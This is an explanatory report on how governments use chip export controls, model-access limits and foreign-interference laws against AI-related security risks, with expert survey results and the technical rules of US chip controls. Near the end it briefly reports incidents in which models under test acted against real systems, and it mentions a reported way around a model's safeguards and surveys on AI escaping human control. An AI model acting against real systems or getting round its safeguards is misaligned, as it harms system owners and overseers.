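# Government tools against AI-related national security risk and foreign interference: the evidence and why experts disagree

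## The risks, the tools and the basic terms

Governments use various tools to stop rival states from gaining dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities and from using AI to interfere in other countries' politics. The best known are US export controls on advanced chips, aimed mainly at China. An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Governments also limit who may use the strongest AI models, ban foreign AI products, screen investment, prosecute covert foreign influence and negotiate with states they distrust. The chip controls are the most sharply disputed of these tools, and much of the dispute depends on a few technical facts about how developers build and run AI models.

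### Chips, compute and weights

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, a computer feeds the network huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand. The finished model is a very long list of numbers, and anyone with the list and enough hardware can run it. A thief who copies the list gets the model without paying to train it.

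*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training, the stage of training that needs the most computing, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips. These are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform many calculations quickly. The computing power they supply is called compute, though writers also use the word for the chips themselves or for a count of calculations.

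Chips are also needed after training, because a computer has to run the model each time someone asks it a question (engineers call this inference). Newer "reasoning" systems need more computing power per question because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. A shortage of chips therefore limits both the size of the models a country can train and the number of people or automated agents that can use them at once. The limit on use has come to matter more. Earlier progress came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training (pre-training), but recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after that stage and from using more computing power when they answer questions.

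Developers release models in two ways. They can keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests, which allows them to watch for misuse and cut customers off. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is what Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, and most others mean by an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall a published model, and users can run it unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. If that gap holds, a government that blocks a rival's access to a closed model delays the rival from getting similar abilities by months, probably not years.

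A rival can also learn from a closed model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, but it can spread abilities quickly.

### The risks

The case for chip controls rests mainly on military use. Armed forces can use AI to sift intelligence, speed up commanders' decisions or steer drones. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a US think tank, traces the US government's concern with compute to AI's growing role in military and cyber power. There is little shared international assessment of the military risks. Qiao and colleagues, whose contributors include Chinese companies and Western universities, acknowledge these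 risks but exclude them from their scope. The risk chapters of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have no section on them either.

AI-aided cyberattacks are better documented. Models can find flaws in software and write malicious code. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI. Defenders can also use models to find and patch flaws, and the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

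The concern about biological and chemical weapons is that AI models could help people without expertise develop them. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice. It is hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold such people back. A small group with an open-weight model could pose this danger without a rival state's involvement, and a ban on selling chips to China would do little to stop that group.

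Theft of AI technology covers stolen model weights, chip designs and trade secrets. It is harmful in itself and also undermines other defences, since a state that steals a model does not need chips to train it, only to run it. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is harder to classify as theft. A developer's terms of use may forbid it, but the copier takes only answers that any customer could have got.

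### What counts as foreign interference

People use the term for the remaining risk, foreign interference, loosely. Here it means covert, deceptive or coercive action by a state in another country's politics or public debate. The three adjectives come from Public Safety Canada's *Understanding foreign interference*, but the Canadian definition also covers threats against dissidents and the theft of technology. Interference includes blackmailing a legislator as well as influence operations, which are organised attempts to shape opinion or behaviour by deceptive means.

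Interference differs from open lobbying and public diplomacy in its method. The latter two also aim to change decisions or opinions, as when an embassy presses ministers on a trade deal or a government addresses foreign audiences under its own name. Canada treats such open advocacy as a normal part of international affairs. New Zealand's Ministry for Ethnic Communities does not count diplomacy, lobbying and other "genuine, overt efforts to gain influence" as interference.

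A spy takes secrets, while someone engaged in foreign interference tries to change what people do or believe. Information gained by spying can be used for interference. In a hypothetical case in the UK government's factsheet *Foreign interference*, an agent cultivates members of Parliament to obtain sensitive information about them, which is espionage. The foreign power then uses the information to coerce them into voting its way, which is interference. Domestic disinformation may involve the same false story and fake accounts as foreign interference, but no foreign state is behind it.

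That foreign link can be hard to establish. In its fourth threat report, the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and attributed 35% of them to Russia or China. The EEAS says both states work through covert networks that let them deny involvement.

British law turns the distinction into a three-part test. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, a prosecutor has to show prohibited conduct, a link to a foreign power, and an "interference effect" that the accused intended or was reckless about. Prohibited conduct means a crime, coercion or a misrepresentation, which can include hiding one's identity or presenting true information in a misleading way. An interference effect could be changing whether or how someone takes part in an election. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

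Other definitions differ in scope. The EEAS defines "foreign information manipulation and interference" as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour by state or non-state actors. The U.S. Code's section *Foreign Malign Influence Center* uses a wider category, which covers any hostile effort by or for certain governments, including those of Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, to influence US policy, elections or public opinion "through overt or covert means". Writing on American elections often uses "interference" much more narrowly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026), James Lindsay reserves the word for covert attempts to disrupt voting or the count and calls the rest influence. A Government of Canada summary of advice from officials, industry and civil society reports "little consensus"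 on the term.

The 2025 race for mayor of New York is a borderline case. CNN (2026), citing the disinformation-tracking firm Alethea Group, reported that accounts of Chinese state-owned media repeatedly amplified President Trump's attacks on Zohran Mamdani, who won. If those accounts carried their owners' names, they didn't deceive anyone about who was speaking, so the Canadian and British tests would probably not cover them unless the posts misled people or hidden accounts inflated their reach. The American statute could cover the same posts if officials judged the effort hostile. Lindsay would count them as influence regardless of who ran the accounts.

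### The tools, sorted by what they do

Some tools deny a rival the inputs of AI. The main example is US controls on chips. Since 2022 the United States has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Controls on remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country over a network, are in the same group. These tools are possible because supply is concentrated. According to American Action Forum figures drawn from Stanford University's AI Index and a semiconductor trade association, US firms' chips made up 96% of global AI compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia alone accounting for 67%. The United States, Europe and Japan together produce 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

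Governments can also limit access to finished models. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the most advanced models of the US company Anthropic. According to the American Action Forum, the administration cited the models' advanced cyber capabilities and a reported way around their safeguards.

Product bans and investment screening work in the opposite direction, by keeping a rival's technology and money out. Australia, for instance, barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. In investment screening, officials review foreign purchases of stakes in sensitive companies and can block them.

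Governments try to counter influence operations by exposing the operators and making their work harder. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, traced 10,500 websites and social media channels involved in incidents in 2025. It now wants to use sanctions, police work and platform regulation against the middlemen and service providers behind them, and to make the public harder to fool.

Governments negotiate to seek limits that a rival will accept. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. For AI in civilian settings, Qiao and colleagues propose more routine measures, namely comparable safety tests, checks on whether safety commitments are kept, and shared incident reports.

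One tool can serve several aims. Officials may restrict chip exports to slow a rival's military, hinder surveillance, protect a commercial lead, or have something to trade in negotiations. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, combines some of these aims. It would write limits on high-end chip exports into law, require the government to verify that recipients do not support threatening military or surveillance activities, and make exports to trusted allies easier. A ban on a foreign chatbot can protect officials' data, keep slanted answers from voters, or protect domestic firms from competition. Whether a tool succeeds depends on its aim. A control that delays Chinese developers by a year may have worked well if the purpose was to gain time, but it has failed if the purpose was to stop them. The American Action Forum recommends the more modest standard of slowing China's progress.

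### Which bodies act

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports of specified items need a licence. The Treasury leads the committee that reviews foreign investment.

Responsibility for countering foreign interference is more scattered, and it has moved. By statute, the Foreign Malign Influence Center, within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is the government's main organisation for analysing intelligence on the subject, and the director may terminate it only after 2028. The office nevertheless moved many of the centre's duties to two other intelligence bodies in 2025. It argued that the centre raised constitutional concerns about coordination with social media companies, according to Defense One's *ODNI assigns two to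 coordinate spy agencies on election security* (2026). According to a commentary for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which opposed the change, the administration had already shut related units at the State Department, Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department. Two intelligence officials then began coordinating work on threats to the 2026 midterm elections. That September, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence (DiMolfetta, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*, 2026).

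The EU divides the work between Brussels and the member states. The European External Action Service (EEAS) monitors information manipulation and opened a hub in 2025 to turn its analysis into quicker responses. The European Commission enforces EU rules on the largest online platforms, and the member states adopt sanctions together. Each member state issues its own export licences, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML, the leading maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, may ship a given machine to China.

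In the United Kingdom, the police and the security service MI5 deal with interference, and the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution under the 2023 offence. Legislation in 2026 allowed the Home Secretary to designate organisations engaged in state threats. The government's June 2026 factsheet, *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026*, likens this to the proscription of terrorist groups and sets out new offences for people who support or assist a designated organisation. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the organisation is or has been involved in espionage, sabotage, foreign interference or similar hostile activity for a foreign power, and must consider designation necessary to protect the country's safety or interests.

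### Who counts as an expert

No single profession covers all this. In surveys, "national security experts" most often means current and former security officials, whose backgrounds vary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 practitioners and specialists between April and July 2026. About 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence agencies, and some had worked in more than one of these. Only 9% had worked in the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. The survey covered topics including nuclear command, biological weapons, information warfare and the loss of human control over AI.

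Security officials, economists, AI researchers and China specialists start from different questions. Suppose a US company applies for a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese cloud provider. A security official asks whether the chips could end up serving the Chinese military, and how bad the worst case would be. An economist asks what a refusal would cost the seller and what the Chinese company would buy instead. The second question is about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. An AI researcher asks how much capability that much compute would add. A China specialist asks how Beijing would interpret a refusal, and whether the refusal would push more Chinese buyers towards Huawei.

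## What surveys of experts show

Writers on AI and national security often report that experts have reached "no consensus". This can mean that most experts are unsure, that they hold firm but opposing views, or that they agree something is dangerous but disagree about what to do.

A minister who asks 100 specialists whether chip controls will hold back China's military needs to know whether they are unsure, disagree on the answer, or disagree only on what to do. If 60 of them don't know, she should probably look for better evidence and prefer measures she can reverse. If 50 say yes and 50 say no, she should find out which assumption divides them, because the average answer is "perhaps", which hardly any of them believes. If nearly all of them fear Chinese military AI but recommend different responses, she needs someone to compare those responses, because more proof of the danger won't help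 her much.

### Economists are unsure about chip controls

The Clark Center for Global Markets regularly polls a panel of economists, most of them at leading American universities. Around September 2025 it asked 45 of them about US export controls on advanced chip technology and equipment, and 41 responded. Panellists say how far they agree with a statement and rate their confidence, and confident answers count for more in the weighted results.

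The first statement was that the controls would substantially help the United States stay technologically dominant in chips for another ten years. The Clark Center's *Chip War* reports that 57% were uncertain, and more of the rest disagreed than agreed. It gives only shares weighted by panellists' confidence. A plain headcount would probably show an even larger uncertain share, because the uncertain panellists likely rated their confidence low. The word "substantially" sets a fairly high bar, since the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines a substantial effect as one large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour involved.

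Much of the doubt concerns the ten-year horizon. In comments to the Clark Center, Ivan Werning of MIT thought the controls would probably help in the short term but was much less sure about a decade, because China is responding and investing. Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth called export restrictions "mildly effective at present" but saw plenty of time for substitution. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale agreed with the statement. She had been a sceptic until her research on semiconductors convinced her that past controls, together with restrictions on Chinese investment, had slowed China down. Some panellists doubted the government more than the controls. Kenneth Judd of Stanford thought well-targeted controls might succeed but didn't expect the government to choose them for the good of the country.

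Economists also distinguished between the short and the long run in an earlier Clark Center poll, taken after the first controls of 2022. David Autor of MIT expected the restrictions to keep China from parity in the short run, "but surely not in the long run". Bengt Holmström, also of MIT, thought they would obviously slow China but was not sure they would improve US leadership. The same economists would probably have agreed more about the effects over three years than over ten.

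The panel was more definite about a side effect of the controls. In the 2025 poll, 63% agreed that they would substantially raise China's presence in the chip industry, 33% were uncertain and 4% disagreed. This is compatible with the first result, since Chinese firms could win a much larger share of the market while American firms keep the technical lead. Some panellists questioned whether the controls would cause the growth. Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth expected China's presence to grow anyway, and Goldberg wrote that if China came to dominate the industry, it would be despite the controls.

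In the poll's most lopsided result, some 80% rejected the statement that historians will credit current US sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs in critical sectors with substantially improving the median American's welfare. This result is easy to misread because the statement combines chip controls with tariffs, which raise prices, and because the standard is one that few people would apply to a security policy. Goldberg, who thinks the controls work, observed that slowing China has little to do with the median citizen's welfare. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought the effect on prosperity was probably negative and the effect on security presumably positive, but could not say which was larger.

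None of the three statements is about AI or China's armed forces, although the Biden administration imposed the controls to slow China's progress in AI. The poll is good evidence that economists are unsure about commercial leadership. A panellist could doubt that the controls will preserve American dominance in chips until 2035 and still think it worth delaying Chinese military AI by two or three years.

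### A split over who will build the strongest models

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. It collected 362 responses, 237 of them complete, from its own members and from partner institutes abroad. The council asked them to set a slider between two forecasts for 2035, one in which only two or three actors could build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and one in which dozens could.

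*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 46% of those who answered expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. Only 10% put the slider anywhere near the middle, so an average of the answers would wrongly suggest that most expected a moderate outcome. Their companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggests that one group expects progress to keep requiring more data and computing power, while the other expects new methods to make strong models small and cheap. The council did not ask about chip controls, but they would have more effect if the first group is right.

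The two groups were not especially sure of their answers, and Brandt and Segal report "a high degree of epistemic humility". The balance between the groups also depended partly on who replied. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49, and the older group made up 41% of those who gave their age. A younger sample might well have produced the opposite majority.

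The same people largely agreed about rules for AI. More than 80% expected little coherence among countries' rules in 2035, and only 5% believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with the technology. When the council asked what might bring about a binding multilateral agreement, the most common answer was a bilateral deal between the United States and China. These answers are forecasts, so they don't show whether people who expect governments to fail at negotiation still want them to try.

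The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar spread on another question in its 2026 survey of 111 security practitioners and specialists, which asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The answers bunched towards the two ends, so quoting only the median would describe a view that few respondents held.

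### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the remedy

The practitioners agreed more about the threats themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that 72% of them placed misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the three greatest AI threats to US national security. Automated disinformation came next with 51%, and no other threat got more than 39%.

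The experts' views on what to do varied more. The institute asked them to rate six broad ways of reducing catastrophic risk on a scale from one to five. They rated testing and evaluation of models highest, followed closely by technical safeguards. International coordination came last, and opinions on it varied most, with sizeable groups at every point on the scale.

The institute published two sets of percentages for these ratings. In its summary of the policy results, 79% have confidence in testing and 74% in technical safeguards; in the detailed finding, the shares who gave a four or five are 74% and 69%. The institute does not explain the difference. The summary may have left "unsure" answers out of the total, which would raise the shares. Testing ranks first and international coordination last in both versions, so the difference matters little.

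Despite the low score for coordination, some 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed and 17% uncertain. Most of the 14 people who chose "other" gave conditional support, for instance because they doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. The two results can be consistent, because the low score was for how well coordination works against catastrophic risks in general, and a person can favour seeking a particular kind of agreement without expecting much from it.

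On the trade-off between developing AI quickly and developing it safely, 38% chose a "balanced" approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Few held strong views, with only 2% strongly prioritising speed and 12% strongly prioritising safety. Of the 42 respondents who answered the section on cybersecurity, 93% wanted some regulatory standard for AI cyber risks, but they divided almost evenly over its form: 36% preferred federal baselines combined with rules for each sector, 31% sector rules alone, and 26% mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

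None of the institute's 58 findings concerns export controls, so the survey provides no evidence on whether security practitioners support or oppose the chip rules.

Two other studies used the Delphi method. The organisers question each expert separately, show the panel an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and then ask everyone to answer again. They may repeat this several times. Anonymity lets a junior specialist contradict a famous one, and lets anyone change their mind without embarrassment. But some people move towards the group's view simply because others hold it. Agreement after several rounds is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who never saw each other's answers, and any disagreement that remains despite this pressure deserves to be taken seriously.

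The larger of the two, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from several countries. They judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so an outcome could count without mass deaths. The experts expected less harm if organisations made "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, but they still gave weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and three other risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. MIT asked about these efforts as a single package and did not ask what any one government tool would contribute.

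RAND, an American research organisation, did ask about separate measures, but with a much smaller panel. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 US-based experts in three rounds in January and February 2025. The panel assessed 11 categories of law and policy that might give AI developers reasons to prevent a catastrophe. It rated most of them as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the three rounds. It rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest.

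The MIT team drew nearly the opposite lesson from its own panel, which held developers and governments chiefly responsible for addressing the risks. The team concluded that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules. The conclusions conflict partly because the RAND experts were asked to consider whether a measure was feasible, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years. A mandatory audit can score badly on feasibility and still be the measure that would work best if Congress passed it. Neither panel was judging tools aimed at a rival state, so their ratings of regulation do not apply to export controls.

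### Who gets asked about export controls

*Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports how 79 former US officials and China experts answered 17 questions between 1 and 18 December 2025, in a survey for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. None of the questions was about US controls on chips or other technology, or about how long the American advantage in chips would last. Two were about rare earths, a group of minerals that many industries need and whose export China has restricted. More than two-thirds of respondents thought China had used those restrictions well in trade negotiations. About half expected China to be able to exploit its dominance in rare earths for up to five more years, and 30% for more than ten.

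Surveys that ask detailed questions about export controls tend to question people at companies that must comply with them. The US-China Business Council surveys its members every year and had 175 respondents in 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* draws on answers from 31 senior compliance staff, whom researchers reached through three industry associations. Such respondents know how long a licence takes and which sales fall through, but they are poorly placed to judge how much a blocked chip would have helped the Chinese army. Their employers also usually gain from looser rules.

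One small exercise did ask people to compare whole systems of control. Teer (2025), in *Semiconductors*, describes a workshop that the EU Institute for Security Studies held in April 2025 for 13 specialists in compliance and related fields from European chip companies and research organisations. It used a short form of the Delphi method, with an anonymous survey, a three-hour discussion and a repeat of the survey. Participants scored four scenarios for January 2029. In the first, Washington rapidly extends its own controls to European firms. In the second, the EU creates a single control system. The third revives the Cold War arrangement under which Western allies jointly restricted technology for the Soviet bloc. In the fourth, the United States and China strike a trade deal and Washington relaxes its controls. Nine people completed the final survey, and their average scores, on a scale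 from 0 to 10, were as follows.

| Scenario | Likely by 2029 | Keeps China's military from growing stronger | Limits China's industrial dominance | Serves EU interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding US controls | 7.9 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Single EU system | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Allied coalition | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| US–China trade deal | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

With only nine participants, small differences in the average scores aren't meaningful. One participant could close the gap between 4.4 and 5.0 by changing a single score by five points. The low scores for the trade deal are more reliable, because no one participant could have produced them. Even so, participants gave the strictest systems only middling scores, and Teer reports that they would accept a system that blocks more exports if it were predictable. The Biden-era chip rules remain in all four scenarios, since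 even the trade deal removes only the controls Washington added after Biden left office. The workshop therefore doesn't show what these specialists think those rules achieved.

Self-selection affects nearly all of this evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 for a completed survey. It acknowledges that its sample probably has too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The Clark Center's standing panel is less affected, but most of its members are general economists, and few have studied semiconductors as Goldberg has.

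Sponsors also matter, mainly because they influence the choice of subject. The institute ran its survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a prohibition on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The questionnaire deals at length with loss of control. The sponsorship doesn't make the answers wrong, and the institute says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but a sponsor with other concerns might have funded questions about chips. The EU funded the European workshop, which measured each scenario against EU interests.

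Most of the samples are also American. All of the institute's and RAND's respondents lived in the United States, as did most of the Clark Center's panel. Of the Council on Foreign Relations respondents who gave a location, 84% said North America. Experts in Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, whose companies bear part of the cost of US controls, barely appear outside Teer's workshop. Opinions in this field also go out of date quickly. RAND's panel answered nearly two years ago, and the Institute for Security and Technology stopped collecting responses on 15 July 2026, shortly before OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which models under test had acted against real systems.

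Researchers rarely ask experts to weigh one government tool against another, and this is the largest gap in the surveys. They could easily adapt a method from the Institute for Security and Technology, which had respondents divide 100 points of funding among six areas of technology. Respondents gave the most, 22 points on average, to AI combined with software and cybersecurity. Having experts divide points among chip controls, limits on model access, investment screening, work against influence operations and negotiation would show whether those who fear the same rival favor the same tools.

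## How the United States restricts exports of AI chips

The surveys contain little about chip controls, so anyone judging those controls has to start with the rules. The rules are long and technical, but an exporter mainly has to work out what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. The answers determine whether the exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and how likely BIS is to grant one.

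### From the control list to the licence

The Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical properties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present system, added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. A chip that meets the limits in entry 3A090 needs a licence to go to China, whether the buyer is a hospital or a missile laboratory.

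BIS also publishes a policy on how its officials will treat licence applications. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, which discourages companies from applying. Case-by-case review has no default answer. For some goods and destinations, BIS provides a licence exception, which is standing permission to export without applying.

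Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first rule, officials presume they will deny licences to export these chips to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. For the other countries where the chips need a licence, they presume approval unless the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in an embargoed country. A Chinese cloud company therefore can't avoid the presumption of denial by taking delivery in another country.

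End-use rules cover what the buyer will do with an item. An exporter who knows that a chip is going into a supercomputer in China needs a licence even if the chip is too slow to fall under entry 3A090. BIS can also tell a company in writing that a particular sale needs a licence because someone might divert the goods to such a use. These letters take effect without a new public rule.

End-user rules cover named organisations, mainly through the Entity List. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on it. They can add an organisation by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one.

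These controls would have little effect if they covered only shipments from the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the advanced ones, which can go from Taiwan to Shanghai without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to a foreign-made chip if a factory made it with certain American technology or software, or with major equipment that is itself a product of that technology. The chip must also meet the limits in entry 3A090, and the seller must know that it is going to China. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American technology, so the first condition excludes few chips.

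The rule also covers chips designed by non-American companies. If a Chinese firm designs its own AI processor and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a licence to send the finished chips to China. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told factories to treat it as a warning sign if a Chinese-owned customer orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A January 2025 rule went further by requiring factories to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest part of entry 3A090 unless they can overcome the presumption in one of several specified ways, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

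### How the rules measure a chip

Since October 2023 entry 3A090 has relied on a number called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

To run an AI model, a chip mostly repeats one operation, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these operations a chip can do per second at its theoretical maximum. The factor of two is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

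Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the large-server version of its H100 chip. That figure assumes the chip skips zeros in the data, which the rules don't allow in the calculation. Without skipping zeros, the chip performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia already counts each multiplication and addition separately, so this figure doesn't need to be doubled. Multiplying it by the bit length of 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832.

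Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced processes. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. BIS added this measure because a designer could otherwise avoid the TPP limit by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. Four quarters of an H100 would each have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit of 4,800, and a buyer could wire them together. Each quarter would still have a density of about 19.4, so the 2023 rule would put it in the strictest category, which includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

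A lower category covers two groups of chips, those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall just outside both groups. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold. If its processor has the same area as the H100's, its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

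| Chip and date | TPP | Limits in force | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2022 | 15,832 | 4,800, combined with a link speed of 600 GB/s (the H100 has 900) | Presumption of denial |
| H20, after October 2023 | 2,368 | 2,400, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | No licence needed under entry 3A090 |
| H200, after October 2023 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Presumption of denial |
| H200, from January 2026 | 15,832 | Below 21,000, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (the H200 has 4,800) | Case-by-case review |

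The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 but has larger, faster memory, so the two chips have the same total processing performance (TPP). That TPP is almost seven times the H20's.

### From military users to the largest possible lead

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted exports to particular Chinese organisations. In 2015, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because the university had used American processors in two supercomputers that officials believed supported nuclear weapons work.

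The October 2022 rule replaced this approach with limits on exports to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, had also made it harder to tell which goods were for a forbidden use. BIS skipped the usual consultation and later argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

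The administration already had a broader aim than keeping chips from the Chinese army. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that in some technologies America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's briefing, presents the October rules as the approach that Sullivan had previewed. A sale to a reliably civilian buyer does no harm if the purpose is only to keep chips from the army, but it matters if the purpose is to preserve a lead. Because the rules applied to all of China, they served both aims, and the administration did not have to choose between them.

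The 2022 test covered a chip only if both its processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips were high. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same processing power, and sold them legally in China for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a measure of performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies abroad, which might otherwise have built data centres outside China and continued training models there.

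In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Until then, Chinese firms that designed their own AI processors could buy these stacks separately, mostly from South Korea. The new rule required a licence for sales to China and used the foreign direct product rule to cover the Korean factories. BIS now aimed to weaken China's ability to make advanced chips as well as to buy them.

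The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious of these restrictions. In its last days, the Biden administration proposed to license exports of advanced chips worldwide, with few restrictions for close allies, limits on quantity for most other countries and a continued block on China. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of some AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to regulate the "global diffusion" of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration took another 18 months to formally rescind most of it, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied.

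### From denial to bargaining

The Trump administration first tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to export its H20 chip because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion and eventually booked $4.5 billion. In July the company announced that US officials had assured it that they would grant licences. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek, as quoted in Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*.

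The chip had not changed in those three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the H20 in a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China in exchange for export licences.

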